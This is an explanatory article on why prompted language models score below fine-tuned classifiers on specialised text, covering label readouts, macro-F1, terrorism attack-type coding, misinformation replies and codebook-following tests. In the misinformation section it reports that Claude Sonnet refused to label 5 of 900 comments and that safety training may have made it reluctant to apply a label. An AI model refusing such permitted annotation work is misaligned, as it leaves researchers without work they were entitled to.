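# Why prompted language models fall behind trained classifiers on specialised text

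## How prompted models and trained classifiers assign labels

Text classification means sorting pieces of text into categories fixed in advance. Mail software separates spam from ordinary messages, hospitals assign billing codes to discharge notes, and political scientists sort newspaper sentences by the position each one attributes to a party. For decades, a program could do this well only after people had labelled many examples by hand. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, can start sorting as soon as a user describes the categories in ordinary language.

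Prompted language models and trained classifiers often give similar results on familiar categories, such as whether a review is positive. But a prompted model, which works from a description of the categories, has often scored lower on specialised text than a far smaller classifier that learned from labelled examples.

### Training on gold labels

A text's gold label is the label a human annotator gave it. A developer trains the classifier on some of the gold labels and tests it on the rest. Annotators usually work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for awkward cases, but over time they form habits that aren't in the codebook.

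Most trained classifiers in the recent literature begin as an encoder, a usually small language model that turns text into numbers. A further layer then predicts a label from those numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder, and RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT descend from it. Developers first train an encoder on unlabelled text by hiding words at random and adjusting the model until it fills the gaps well. Bucher and Martini explain in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) that after this stage the encoder already gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, even when they share few words. Older "bag of words" classifiers only counted how often each word occurred and ignored word order.

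Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The developer attaches a small layer with one output per category. For each training text the layer produces a score for every category, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the score of the gold label rises and the others fall. After several passes through the examples, the model has in effect drawn boundaries through the space of encoded texts, and a new text gets the label of the region it lands in. (For models with billions of weights, developers often use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.)

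A trained classifier learns the annotators' rule from labelled examples, so nobody has to state it. The names of the categories don't matter either, so a developer could call them 0, 1 and 2 and get the same classifier. If annotators always put complaints about late refunds under "delivery", the classifier will learn to do the same, however odd the choice looks to an outsider. But people have to label the examples first. Bucher and Martini found that RoBERTa Large, an encoder with 355 million weights, improved quickly until it had between 200 and 500 labelled examples, and slowly after that. Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) point out in *Jev in the Wild* that changing the categories often means new labels and new training.

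### Working from instructions

In zero-shot prompting, a user instructs a language model to classify text without giving it labelled examples or training it further. The prompt contains the text, the names of the permitted labels and perhaps a definition of each. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt, also without changing the model's weights. The model's associations with a label such as "anger" come from its earlier training and from the prompt.

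Prompts differ a good deal in how much they explain the labels. Bucher and Martini's prompt for detecting anger gave the model the labels "Angry" and "Non-Angry" and told it to judge the anger in the text, without defining either label. The prompts in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) include each dataset's own label definitions word for word. Both approaches count as zero-shot, but their results don't measure the same thing.

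Most prompted models are decoders, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, a decoder assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A procedure called the readout must then convert the decoder's output into one label from the user's list.

### Three readouts and one support ticket

Suppose a software company receives this message: "You charged me twice this month, and the app crashes whenever I open the invoice. Please refund one payment." The company wants to assign it to billing, technical fault or account access. The message and all the numbers given for it below are invented.

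The most common way to get a label from a prompted model is to let it write a reply and then match the reply to a label. If a model sorting tickets writes "Billing", the program ignores the capital letter and assigns the ticket to billing. On another run the model might write "Payment dispute", which is a sensible description but matches no label, so the program must ask again, pick the nearest label or record an error. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) contrasts this with an encoder that has a classification layer, which always returns one of its classes.

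Label scoring avoids the written reply. The program takes each permitted label in turn and computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the prompt. A name of two tokens tends to have a lower probability than a name of one, simply because it multiplies two fractions, so programs often divide by length. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, give the usual form. Write $\pi$ for the prompt including the text, $o_i$ for the name of option $i$, and $|o_i|$ for its number of tokens. Then

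$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log P(o_i \mid \pi), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(\ell_j)}.$$

The first expression is the length-normalised log-probability of a label. The second, the softmax, turns the $k$ values into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the ticket:

| Label | Token probabilities | Whole name | $\ell_i$ | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
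| technical fault | 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.12 | −1.06 | 0.37 |
| account access | 0.05 × 0.80 | 0.04 | −1.61 | 0.21 |

Billing wins narrowly. Without the division by length, it would have won easily, with 0.71 against 0.21 and 0.07, so the probabilities from this readout depend on a technical choice unrelated to the ticket. The winning label is less sensitive to such choices, at least in the tests that Azizi and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. Scoring the whole label name and scoring only its first distinguishing token gave accuracies that agreed within the margin of error.

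The newest readout is that of the decision model, a model or service that returns a probability for each option in a list supplied by the caller and generates no text. TypeSafe, a company in San Francisco, released the first product described this way, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Jev can choose among named options, rate a text on a rubric, or give the probability that a statement is true. Open imitations followed within days, and one public leaderboard listed about 150 by November (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*).

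TypeSafe has not published how Jev works internally. In the open models that Azizi and colleagues examined, the program inserts a marker into the input for each option, and the encoder produces a number $z_i$ at each marker. A softmax over $z_i/\tau$ turns these numbers into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far apart the probabilities are. If the ticket produces 2.0 for billing, 1.0 for technical fault and −0.5 for account access, then $\tau = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Raising $\tau$ to 2 brings them closer together, at 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, without changing their order. Developers set $\tau$ to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe wants answers with a stated probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time.

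The format is less new than its name suggests. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and found clear gains in speed and cost, but no sign that the format itself makes answers more accurate than ordinary label scoring. Rastogi and Saravia tested this more directly by building five different scoring layers on the same small language model and training them all on the same data. Accuracies ranged from 81.3% to 82.0%. Moving one of those layers from a model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 4 billion raised accuracy by 4 points on the sources used in training and 11 on new ones. As in this experiment, developers train these systems on labelled decisions, but their use is zero-shot because none of those labels come from the task at hand.

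### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the gold label. It is easy to understand, and it misleads whenever one category is rare. Take 100 invented tickets, with the gold label in the rows and the model's answer in the columns:

| Gold label | billing | technical fault | account access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 57 | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| technical fault | 2 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
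| account access | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The model is right on 57 + 32 + 1 = 90 tickets, an accuracy of 0.90. Yet it missed five of the six customers who could not get into their accounts. Recall exposes this: it is the share of a category's texts that the model finds, here 1 in 6, or 0.17. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. For account access it is a perfect 1.00, because the model used the label once and happened to be right, which is why neither figure is much use alone. F1, their harmonic mean, stays low if either is low:

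$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F1 score is 0.93 for billing, 0.91 for technical fault and 0.29 for account access. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.71, so the six locked-out customers count as much as the sixty with billing questions. Most of the studies of specialised text use macro-F1, and a "point" means 0.01.

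### The results of 2024, and what has changed

By 2024 chat models were good enough that researchers could reasonably ask whether labelled examples still mattered. Bucher and Martini compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all prompted zero-shot, with five kinds of fine-tuned model on four tasks from political science. They trained each fine-tuned model three times and tested it on 200 texts it had not met. The chat models labelled the full datasets. These are the macro-F1 scores, with a baseline that gives every text the most common label:

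| Task | Most common label | Best chat model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of *New York Times* coverage of the US economy | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Anger in German political texts | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Nationalist parties' opposition to the European Union | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

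Bucher and Martini conclude that zero-shot prompting handles standard tasks but performs poorly on specialised ones. They are probably right about the direction, but much of the size of the gaps comes from the prompts. The prompt for the Kavanaugh tweets offered a negative or positive "attitudinal stance towards" without naming a target. A tweet attacking the senators who opposed Kavanaugh is hostile in tone but supports the nomination, and the prompt doesn't specify which of the two to label. In the European task, the human coders' middle category included criticism of EU policies and demands for reform, and it covered 83% of the texts. The corresponding label in the prompt was "Pro-Leave demands". A party that wants to reform the EU and stay in it belongs in the coders' middle category but, if the prompt is read literally, in "Neutral towards Leave demands".

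On the anger task, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus each scored an accuracy of 0.15, although the question had only two possible answers. A model that could not recognise anger would do far better by guessing, and reversing every answer would raise the accuracy to 0.85, close to that of the fine-tuned models. A label reversed somewhere in the processing would produce this pattern, so the score is poor evidence that the models misunderstood anger. The newspaper task is therefore the cleanest of the four comparisons, because its prompt did describe the question, and the gap there was 6 points.

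Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with GPT-3.5 and with models from the Flan-T5 and LLaMA families on 16 datasets. Fine-tuning on the full training data generally gave better results. With only one labelled example per category, the order reversed, as one would expect if the encoder's advantage comes from the labelled examples.

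Later models appear to have narrowed the gap in some cases. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested four emotions in ten datasets and found the best zero-shot systems about one macro-F1 point behind encoders fine-tuned on each dataset. Its test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five points. Elsewhere the gap persists. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Jev fell short of the published method on 34 of 46 test sets and equalled or beat it on the other 12.

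In all these comparisons, the fine-tuned model learned from labels assigned by the same annotators who labelled the test set, or at least under the same guidelines. The prompted model received at most a written description of those guidelines. A test score measures agreement with the annotators, including their habits and mistakes, which only the fine-tuned model had a chance to learn. The comparisons are still a fair guide to which system to use when labels exist, but they are much weaker evidence of which model understands the texts better.

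### Three explanations and the errors they predict

Suppose the staff who sort tickets at the invented company send any ticket that mentions a crash to the engineers first, whatever else the customer wants. The gold label for the double-charge ticket is then "technical fault", and all three readouts are wrong. The staff's rule is an annotation convention, a rule the annotators followed that isn't stated in the label's name. The resulting error is an example of label misalignment, a difference between how the model interprets a label and what the annotators meant by it. (This is unrelated to the alignment of an AI system's goals.) A classifier trained on a few hundred old tickets would probably have learned the rule from their labels alone.

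If label misalignment is the main cause of the gap, errors should concentrate in particular cells of the confusion table, here the one for tickets with the gold label "technical fault" that the model sent to billing. Other capable models should tend to make the same mistakes. Rewording the prompt should have little effect on these errors, but adding the labelling rule to it should remove many of them. Bucher and Martini report that in exploratory runs, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled examples in the prompt did not improve their results, which fits this explanation badly. A few examples may not be enough to convey a convention, or those models may have been poor at using them.

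Invalid labels are outputs outside the permitted set, like "Payment dispute" above; many papers call them hallucinated labels. They are the easiest of the three causes to detect because they appear in an extra column of the confusion table, but published results can omit them. Bucher and Martini repeated each prompt until the model returned a permitted label, so the number of invalid labels cannot be recovered from their scores. Label scoring and decision models cannot produce invalid labels, and neither can constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would lead outside the permitted set.

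How much accuracy improves from repairing invalid replies depends on how many there are. If 3% of a model's replies are invalid, a perfect repair adds at most 3 points. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that kept a model's weights fixed and changed only how its answers were read. Choosing the highest-scoring option gave the same answer as free generation whenever the generated answer was valid. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose by 1.88 points, all from replies that had been invalid.

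Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task. Replacing "choose one label" with "select one category" tests for it. Adding a missing rule does not, because the rule gives the model new information about the task, and any improvement suggests label misalignment. A sensitive model's accuracy should vary across equivalent prompts. Individual texts should switch labels even when overall accuracy stays the same, since gains and losses can cancel. Part of the variation may come from a tendency to assign certain labels regardless of the text, which label-bias correction is meant to remove.

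Prompt sensitivity can explain the gap between a prompted model and a trained classifier only if some ordinary wordings score close to the classifier. If ten wordings differ by two points and all fall fifteen points short, something else is causing the gap. The best wording's score is also not a fair measure of what a user would get, because finding that wording requires gold labels. Piccolo and colleagues note that a prompt chosen with labelled data is no longer zero-shot.

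## Terrorist attacks sorted into nine types

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiled the Global Terrorism Database, which lists terrorist attacks around the world since 1970. Its coders filled in dozens of fields for each attack, such as the weapon, the target and the type of attack, and wrote a short summary of most attacks since 1997. In March 2026 Shreyas Meher used the attack type field, which has nine possible values, to compare three trained classifiers with six prompted language models. START has published its codebook, so anyone can check the models' errors against the rules the coders followed.

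Two of the trained classifiers are encoders. ConfliBERT has 110 million weights, and its developers pre-trained it on a large collection of text about conflict and political violence. Confli-mBERT, with 177 million, is Meher's own fine-tuned version of the general-purpose ModernBERT. The third, ConflLlama, is a fine-tuned decoder with 8 billion weights. Meher trained Confli-mBERT on 170,623 attacks from before 2017, which took about four hours on one graphics processor and cost between $5 and $15. The test set held 37,709 later attacks. The prompted models labelled a sample of 2,000 of them, and these are the scores of all nine models on that sample:

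| Model | Method | Accuracy | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | trained | 79.7% | 0.831 | 0.708 |
| Confli-mBERT | trained | 75.8% | 0.797 | 0.580 |
| ConflLlama | trained | 72.9% | 0.759 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompted, commercial | 65.9% | 0.730 | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | prompted, commercial | 61.0% | 0.664 | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | prompted, commercial | 56.5% | 0.665 | 0.492 |
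| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | prompted, local | 51.9% | 0.555 | 0.371 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | prompted, local | 31.3% | 0.348 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | prompted, local | 31.1% | 0.334 | 0.215 |

Accuracy is stricter here than usual. START's coders can record up to three types for one attack, so a model makes a yes-or-no decision for each of the nine types, and Meher counts the attack as correct only if all nine decisions are right. Suppose gunmen storm a hotel, take hostages and set off a bomb in the lobby, and the coders record both a barricade incident and a bombing. A model that predicts only a bombing gets eight of the nine decisions right, but the attack is counted as wrong. Scoring each decision separately would be far too lenient, because a model that predicted none of the types would still get eight out of nine right for most attacks. Micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all types before computing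 F1, gives partial credit. ConfliBERT leads Gemini by 10 points on micro-F1 and by 14 on accuracy.

Meher concludes that no zero-shot model matched any of the fine-tuned ones. This holds for accuracy and micro-F1. On macro-F1, Gemini came out slightly ahead of Confli-mBERT, which did very badly on the rarest types. The F1 scores for each type show where the differences lie:

| Attack type | Share | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
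|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing/explosion | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Armed assault | 25.5% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Unknown | 10.6% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Facility/infrastructure attack | 10.3% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
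| Unarmed assault | 0.8% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Barricade incident | 0.6% | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Gemini matches the trained encoders on bombings. Words like "detonated" and "explosive" usually identify a bombing, even for a model that was not trained on this database. Gemini also has the best score on hijackings, but the sample contained only eight, so one or two attacks could account for its lead.

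Assassinations are harder to classify because the coders' rule is less obvious. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an assassination is an attack meant to kill specific, prominent people. Killing an ordinary police officer is an armed assault. Killing a minister with a bomb is still an assassination, because START ranks the nine types and puts assassination first. The codebook also has odder rules, under which throwing grenades while firing guns counts only as an armed assault, and "unarmed assault" includes attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. ConfliBERT, which was trained on the coders' decisions, led Gemini by 20 points on assassinations. Confli-mBERT was trained on them too but led by only 5, so the rule is apparently also hard to learn from examples.

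### Attacks of unknown type

By far the largest difference is on "Unknown", where the commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09 and the two encoders scored 0.61 and 0.65. About 210 of the 2,000 attacks belong to this type. A model would get an F1 of 0.03 if it correctly labelled three of them and used the label for no other attack, and 0.19 if it labelled every attack "Unknown".

START uses the label "Unknown" when the available information does not reveal the type of attack. Suppose a summary reads, "Assailants attacked a village before dawn. Three residents were killed." Most readers will picture men with guns and answer "armed assault". A coder who wants evidence of a weapon before choosing that type will record Unknown. The summary gives a time, a place and a death toll but doesn't mention a weapon, and only someone who knows the coders' standard of evidence can tell that this detail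 was needed.

This is why nobody can infer what a residual category covers from its name. "Kidnapping" refers to something a reader can look for in the text. "Unknown", like "other" or "miscellaneous", covers whatever the remaining categories leave out, so its boundary depends on how those categories are defined and how much the coders were willing to guess. Two teams could use the same nine names and disagree about how to label the village summary. Meher's prompt told the models to choose "Unknown" if the description was vague or unclear, but that is a poor paraphrase of START's rule, and the village summary would not meet it.

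Training helps with attacks of unknown type, but ConfliBERT still found at most 58% of them in the full test set. It classified 2,381 correctly and labelled another 1,717 as armed assaults, even though it had been trained on the coders' own decisions. Some of the remaining errors may reflect inconsistency in how the coders applied the category.

The Unknown category also accounts for a large part of the overall gap. Average F1 over the other eight types is 0.715 for ConfliBERT and 0.671 for Gemini, which cuts the difference in macro-F1 from 10.6 points to 4.4. Unknown attacks also contribute to some of that remaining difference, because each one that a model labels as armed assault lowers its precision on armed assault. The effect on accuracy is smaller. Unknown attacks make up about a tenth of the sample, so finding 58% of them accounts for roughly 6 points of ConfliBERT's 14-point lead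 over Gemini.

### What the prompted models had to work with

The prompt listed the names of the nine types but left out START's definitions and order of precedence, which would have fitted easily. As a result, the prompt did not include the rule that a bomb meant for a minister counts as an assassination.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) puts START's rules into its prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Definitions can matter a good deal in such tasks. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), four small open models sorted political events into 15 categories, and adding definitions and coding rules to the category names raised the mean macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633.

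Meher writes in the main text that the models saw no labelled examples, but prints five in the appendix and describes sending them with every attack. If the appendix is right, this was few-shot prompting, and the examples may have hurt performance somewhat. In one, gunmen fire on civilians at a market, and the supplied answer gives assassination a probability of 0.4, although START's definition of assassination excludes attacks on people who were not singled out. None of the five examples shows an attack of unknown type.

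The answer format was also awkward for attacks with several types. Meher asked for probabilities that add up to 1, and the fifth example splits a hotel siege between three types as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the siege would get no label. A trained encoder gives each type a separate probability, so all three can pass the cut-off.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 had the two weakest results, both 31%, probably because of a problem with the required format or with reading their answers rather than difficulty classifying terrorist attacks. Bombings make up 35.9% of the sample, so a program that always answered "bombing" would be right about 36% of the time, or slightly less because some bombings have a second type. Meher puts both models marginally above such a program, but their results are below it. On bombings, Gemma 2 scored 0.48, while the same program would get 0.53. A model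 with 9 billion weights should be able to recognise a bombing. Both models were also among the four that He and colleagues tested, with far better average results on more categories.

The commercial models were fast and inexpensive, and labelling the 2,000 attacks with all three cost $1.73. Given these models and the missing definitions, Meher's comparison is a fair test of what a researcher gets from a quick prompt and a cheap model, but weak evidence of what prompting can do.

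A comparison on another conflict database avoids one of these difficulties by testing the same model both prompted and fine-tuned. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, sorted 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon into six types. The small model Llama 3.2 reached an accuracy of 79% in Nigeria and 69% in Cameroon when prompted. After LoRA fine-tuning on African conflict events, it reached 97% and 96%, about the same as a fine-tuned ConfliBERT. The advantage of trained classifiers in this field therefore comes mostly from the labels, and a decoder can benefit from them as much as an encoder. The prompted models also made systematic errors. Gemma 3 labelled 18% of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake, which is the kind of pattern label misalignment would produce.

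### Replies to misinformation

One could object to Meher's results that a stronger model would have closed the gap. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) offers some evidence from a different task. It reports results on 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims: that one couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that a photograph proved a deported man's gang membership. Annotators labelled each comment "belief" if it spread the claim, "fact-check" if it corrected it, and "other" if it did neither. Each label covers a third of the comments.

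Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, and tested them on comments held out from training. The seven zero-shot models were three sizes of Llama, Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and BART-MNLI, which scores how well each label follows from the text. The labels for these models were "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62. Haiku, the best zero-shot model, reached 0.50, and the more capable Sonnet reached 0.42.

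Most of the zero-shot models did worst on belief. RoBERTa's F1 there was 0.52, Haiku's 0.34 and Sonnet's 0.17. Larger Llama models scored lower, with F1 falling from 0.47 to 0.32 to 0.24, although the smallest model's score came partly at the expense of "other". Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's result to safety training, which they think makes it less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation. Sonnet refused to label only 5 of the 900 comments, and an earlier version of the model labelled those.

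The annotators' guidelines suggest a simpler explanation. They defined "belief" to include outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls to action for the water claim, and ridicule and political jokes for the bleach claim. A person who writes "boycott them" under a video about water has perhaps accepted its claim, but few readers would describe the comment as spreading misinformation. A model that applies the label literally will classify the comment as "other", and a more capable model may well apply the label more literally.

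Lee and colleagues also ran the models with six narrower labels for each topic, and the results fit this explanation. Sonnet's macro-F1 rose by 27 points on the water claim, where the labels included "outrage", but by only 6 on the bleach claim, where no label covered ridicule, and that smaller gain could be chance. Sonnet now averaged 0.57 over the three topics, against 0.48 for Haiku and 0.62 for the trained RoBERTa. Sonnet, the stronger of the two prompted models, came closer to RoBERTa once the labels described what the annotators had counted, but it still trailed on every topic, by 4, 10 and 2 points. Lee and colleagues tested nothing stronger than Sonnet, and they wrote the narrower labels after studying the annotated comments, so Sonnet's improvement depended on gold labels too.

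## Political codebooks that redefine ordinary words

Meher's prompt named START's nine attack types but left out their definitions. Other researchers have put the whole codebook into the prompt, which should remove most label misalignment if the models apply the definitions.

### What counts as a protest

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished background concepts from systematised concepts. A background concept is the broad set of meanings people associate with a word such as "protest". A systematised concept is the specific version a research project adopts and writes down, usually in a codebook.

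A background concept such as protest can be systematised in several ways. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events from news reports, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. If a thousand people gather to cheer a president's new trade policy, the consortium's coders record a rally, while coders using CAMEO record a form of diplomatic cooperation.

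*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares these two codebooks with two others and finds that they also differ on strikes, online protests, violence by protesters and the minimum number of people. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows could therefore have different correct labels in different projects. A prompt that only asks "Is this a protest?" does not specify which definition the researcher wants.

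### A violent crowd in Pakistan

In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Halterman and Keith had already tested whether language models can work from a full codebook. They used three codebooks and texts that human coders had labelled. The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook has 8 classes. BFRS, a database of political violence in Pakistan, has 12, and the Manifesto Project, which codes party manifestos sentence by sentence, has 142. They rewrote each codebook in a fixed format, with a definition, clarifications and exclusions for each label, and put the whole codebook into the prompt. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights: Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B.

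The BFRS codebook separates riots from violent political demonstrations. A riot is a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that becomes violent, and no group involved may be a state force. A violent political demonstration is a crowd that mobilises in response to a political event and at some point becomes violent, whichever side starts the violence.

In one of the news items, Shia schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a student detained by the Rangers, a paramilitary force. Scuffles and firing followed when the boys met Rangers at a barricade. Under the codebook, this is a "violent political demonstration", because the crowd had gathered over a political demand and the event turned violent. A newspaper might well call it a riot, but the codebook excludes that label because one side was a state force. An exception makes an event a riot if it includes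 two or more clashes involving the police, but this item describes only one.

Mistral-7B also produced that label. Its explanation was that the event was not a riot because the crowd "was not clashing with another group", although the boys had clashed with the Rangers. Under the rule, the label depends on what kind of group the Rangers were. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but nothing in this one suggests that the model used the rule.

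Other examples in the codebook are further from ordinary usage. A mob beating up police officers during a raid on a gambling den counts as a violent political demonstration because the police were involved, although nothing about the event sounds political. A land dispute in which rivals killed a man and injured his brother counts as a riot, although the text mentions no large groups. Across 4,495 Pakistani texts, Mistral-7B found only 33% of the events that coders had labelled riots.

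### Seven tests of codebook-following

A high score would not prove that a model had applied the definitions, since the name of a label is often enough to guess what it covers. Halterman and Keith therefore designed seven behavioural tests. Each makes a controlled change to the prompt, or asks a question with a known answer, and checks the output. Four of them need no gold labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to annotate:

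- **Permitted labels.** The researcher counts how often the model returns a label that exists in the codebook.
- **Definitions.** The researcher copies a definition from the codebook, submits it as the text to classify, and checks whether the model returns the matching label.
- **Examples.** The researcher does the same with the codebook's own examples.
- **Order.** The researcher reverses or shuffles the list of categories and counts how many answers change. Ideally none would.

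Three of the models did well on the tests of permitted labels, definitions and examples, which require little more than finding a passage in the prompt. All four changed some answers when the order of the codebook's categories changed. Halterman and Keith dropped OLMo-7B because it did very badly overall, and Mistral-NeMo-12B because its small advantage did not justify the extra computing.

The other three tests compare the model's answers with gold labels:

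- **An arbitrary exclusion.** The researcher adds a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model sees all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. Only when both contain the addition should it reject the category, and it passes only if all four answers are right.
- **Generic names.** Labels such as LABEL_1 replace the real names, so the model has to rely on the definitions.
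- **Swapped names.** Each definition appears under the name of another category. If the definition of a riot appears under "terrorism", the correct answer for a riot is "terrorism".

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on the elephant test and lost accuracy with generic and swapped names. The elephant result is probably the most relevant to normal use, because real codebooks contain many exclusions. No researcher would deliberately swap the names, and a careful human coder might assume the swap was a mistake.

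### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Halterman and Keith then fine-tuned the two remaining models on each dataset, using a memory-saving variant of LoRA. They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so that rare classes count for less than in macro-F1:

| Texts | Most common label | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Mistral-7B, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
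|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Party manifestos | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | ran out of memory | 0.38 |

The reported improvement of "up to 55%" is relative. Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani texts rose from 0.53 to 0.82, a gain of 29 points, or 55% of its starting score. The same model's score on manifestos more than doubled, so 55% isn't the largest relative gain in the table.

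The format of the codebook also mattered. When given the Crowd Counting Consortium's original text instead of the rewritten version, the prompted models scored 0.48 and 0.51, no better than a program that always gives the most common label. Removing parts of the Pakistani codebook generally lowered Mistral-7B's score. But after Halterman and Keith had cut the codebook down to names and definitions, removing the definitions too raised the score.

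In a review of 136 of Mistral-7B's prompted answers, half of those on the Pakistani texts misapplied the codebook, but none broke the rules about permitted labels. Invalid labels therefore can't explain much of the 29-point gain from fine-tuning there. On the manifestos, 45% of the answers broke those rules. For example, given a promise of immediate permanent residency for new spouses, Mistral-7B made up a label about residency for spouses instead of choosing "minority groups". The 62 manifesto sentences in the sample covered 50 classes, so rare classes are overrepresented and the 45% is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

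Some of the valid answers seemed to be based on individual words. Mistral-7B labelled a gathering outside a statehouse a rally, apparently because "rally" appeared in the first sentence, but it was a demonstration under the consortium's definition. Halterman and Keith also disagreed with the human coders' label in 4 to 10% of each sample.

Fine-tuning did not teach the models to follow codebooks in general. Even models fine-tuned on more than one codebook performed poorly on a codebook left out of their training. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, which repeated the swapped-names test on all three datasets. Mistral-7B followed the definition for 3 to 13% of texts and gave the original label for 21 to 56%. Fine-tuning it and Llama-3.1-8B on the original labels increased how often both models gave those labels by 5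 to 29 percentage points, but hardly changed how often they followed the definitions. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions for about a quarter of the protest and Pakistani texts, but for none of the manifesto sentences.

### Newer models and competing definitions

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model labelled the same 3,249 texts under five published definitions of protest, answering "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". As a control, the researchers paraphrased two of the definitions without changing their rules. On average, switching between definitions changed 40 to 47% of the labels, while a paraphrase changed 6 to 12%.

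Many of the labels changed as the definitions required. The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 edition no longer covers strikes or picketing by striking workers. When dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike, all three models included the event under the 2021 edition and excluded it under the 2024 edition. They also included a protest by about a dozen people outside a high school when the definition required three participants, and excluded it when the definition required 50. Between the consortium's two editions, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

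However, the models were not fully consistent. Mamaev and colleagues tested START's definition of assassination, which includes failed attempts, and a stricter version that includes only successful ones. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the broader one, but 5 to 10% of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition did not get the same label under the broader one.

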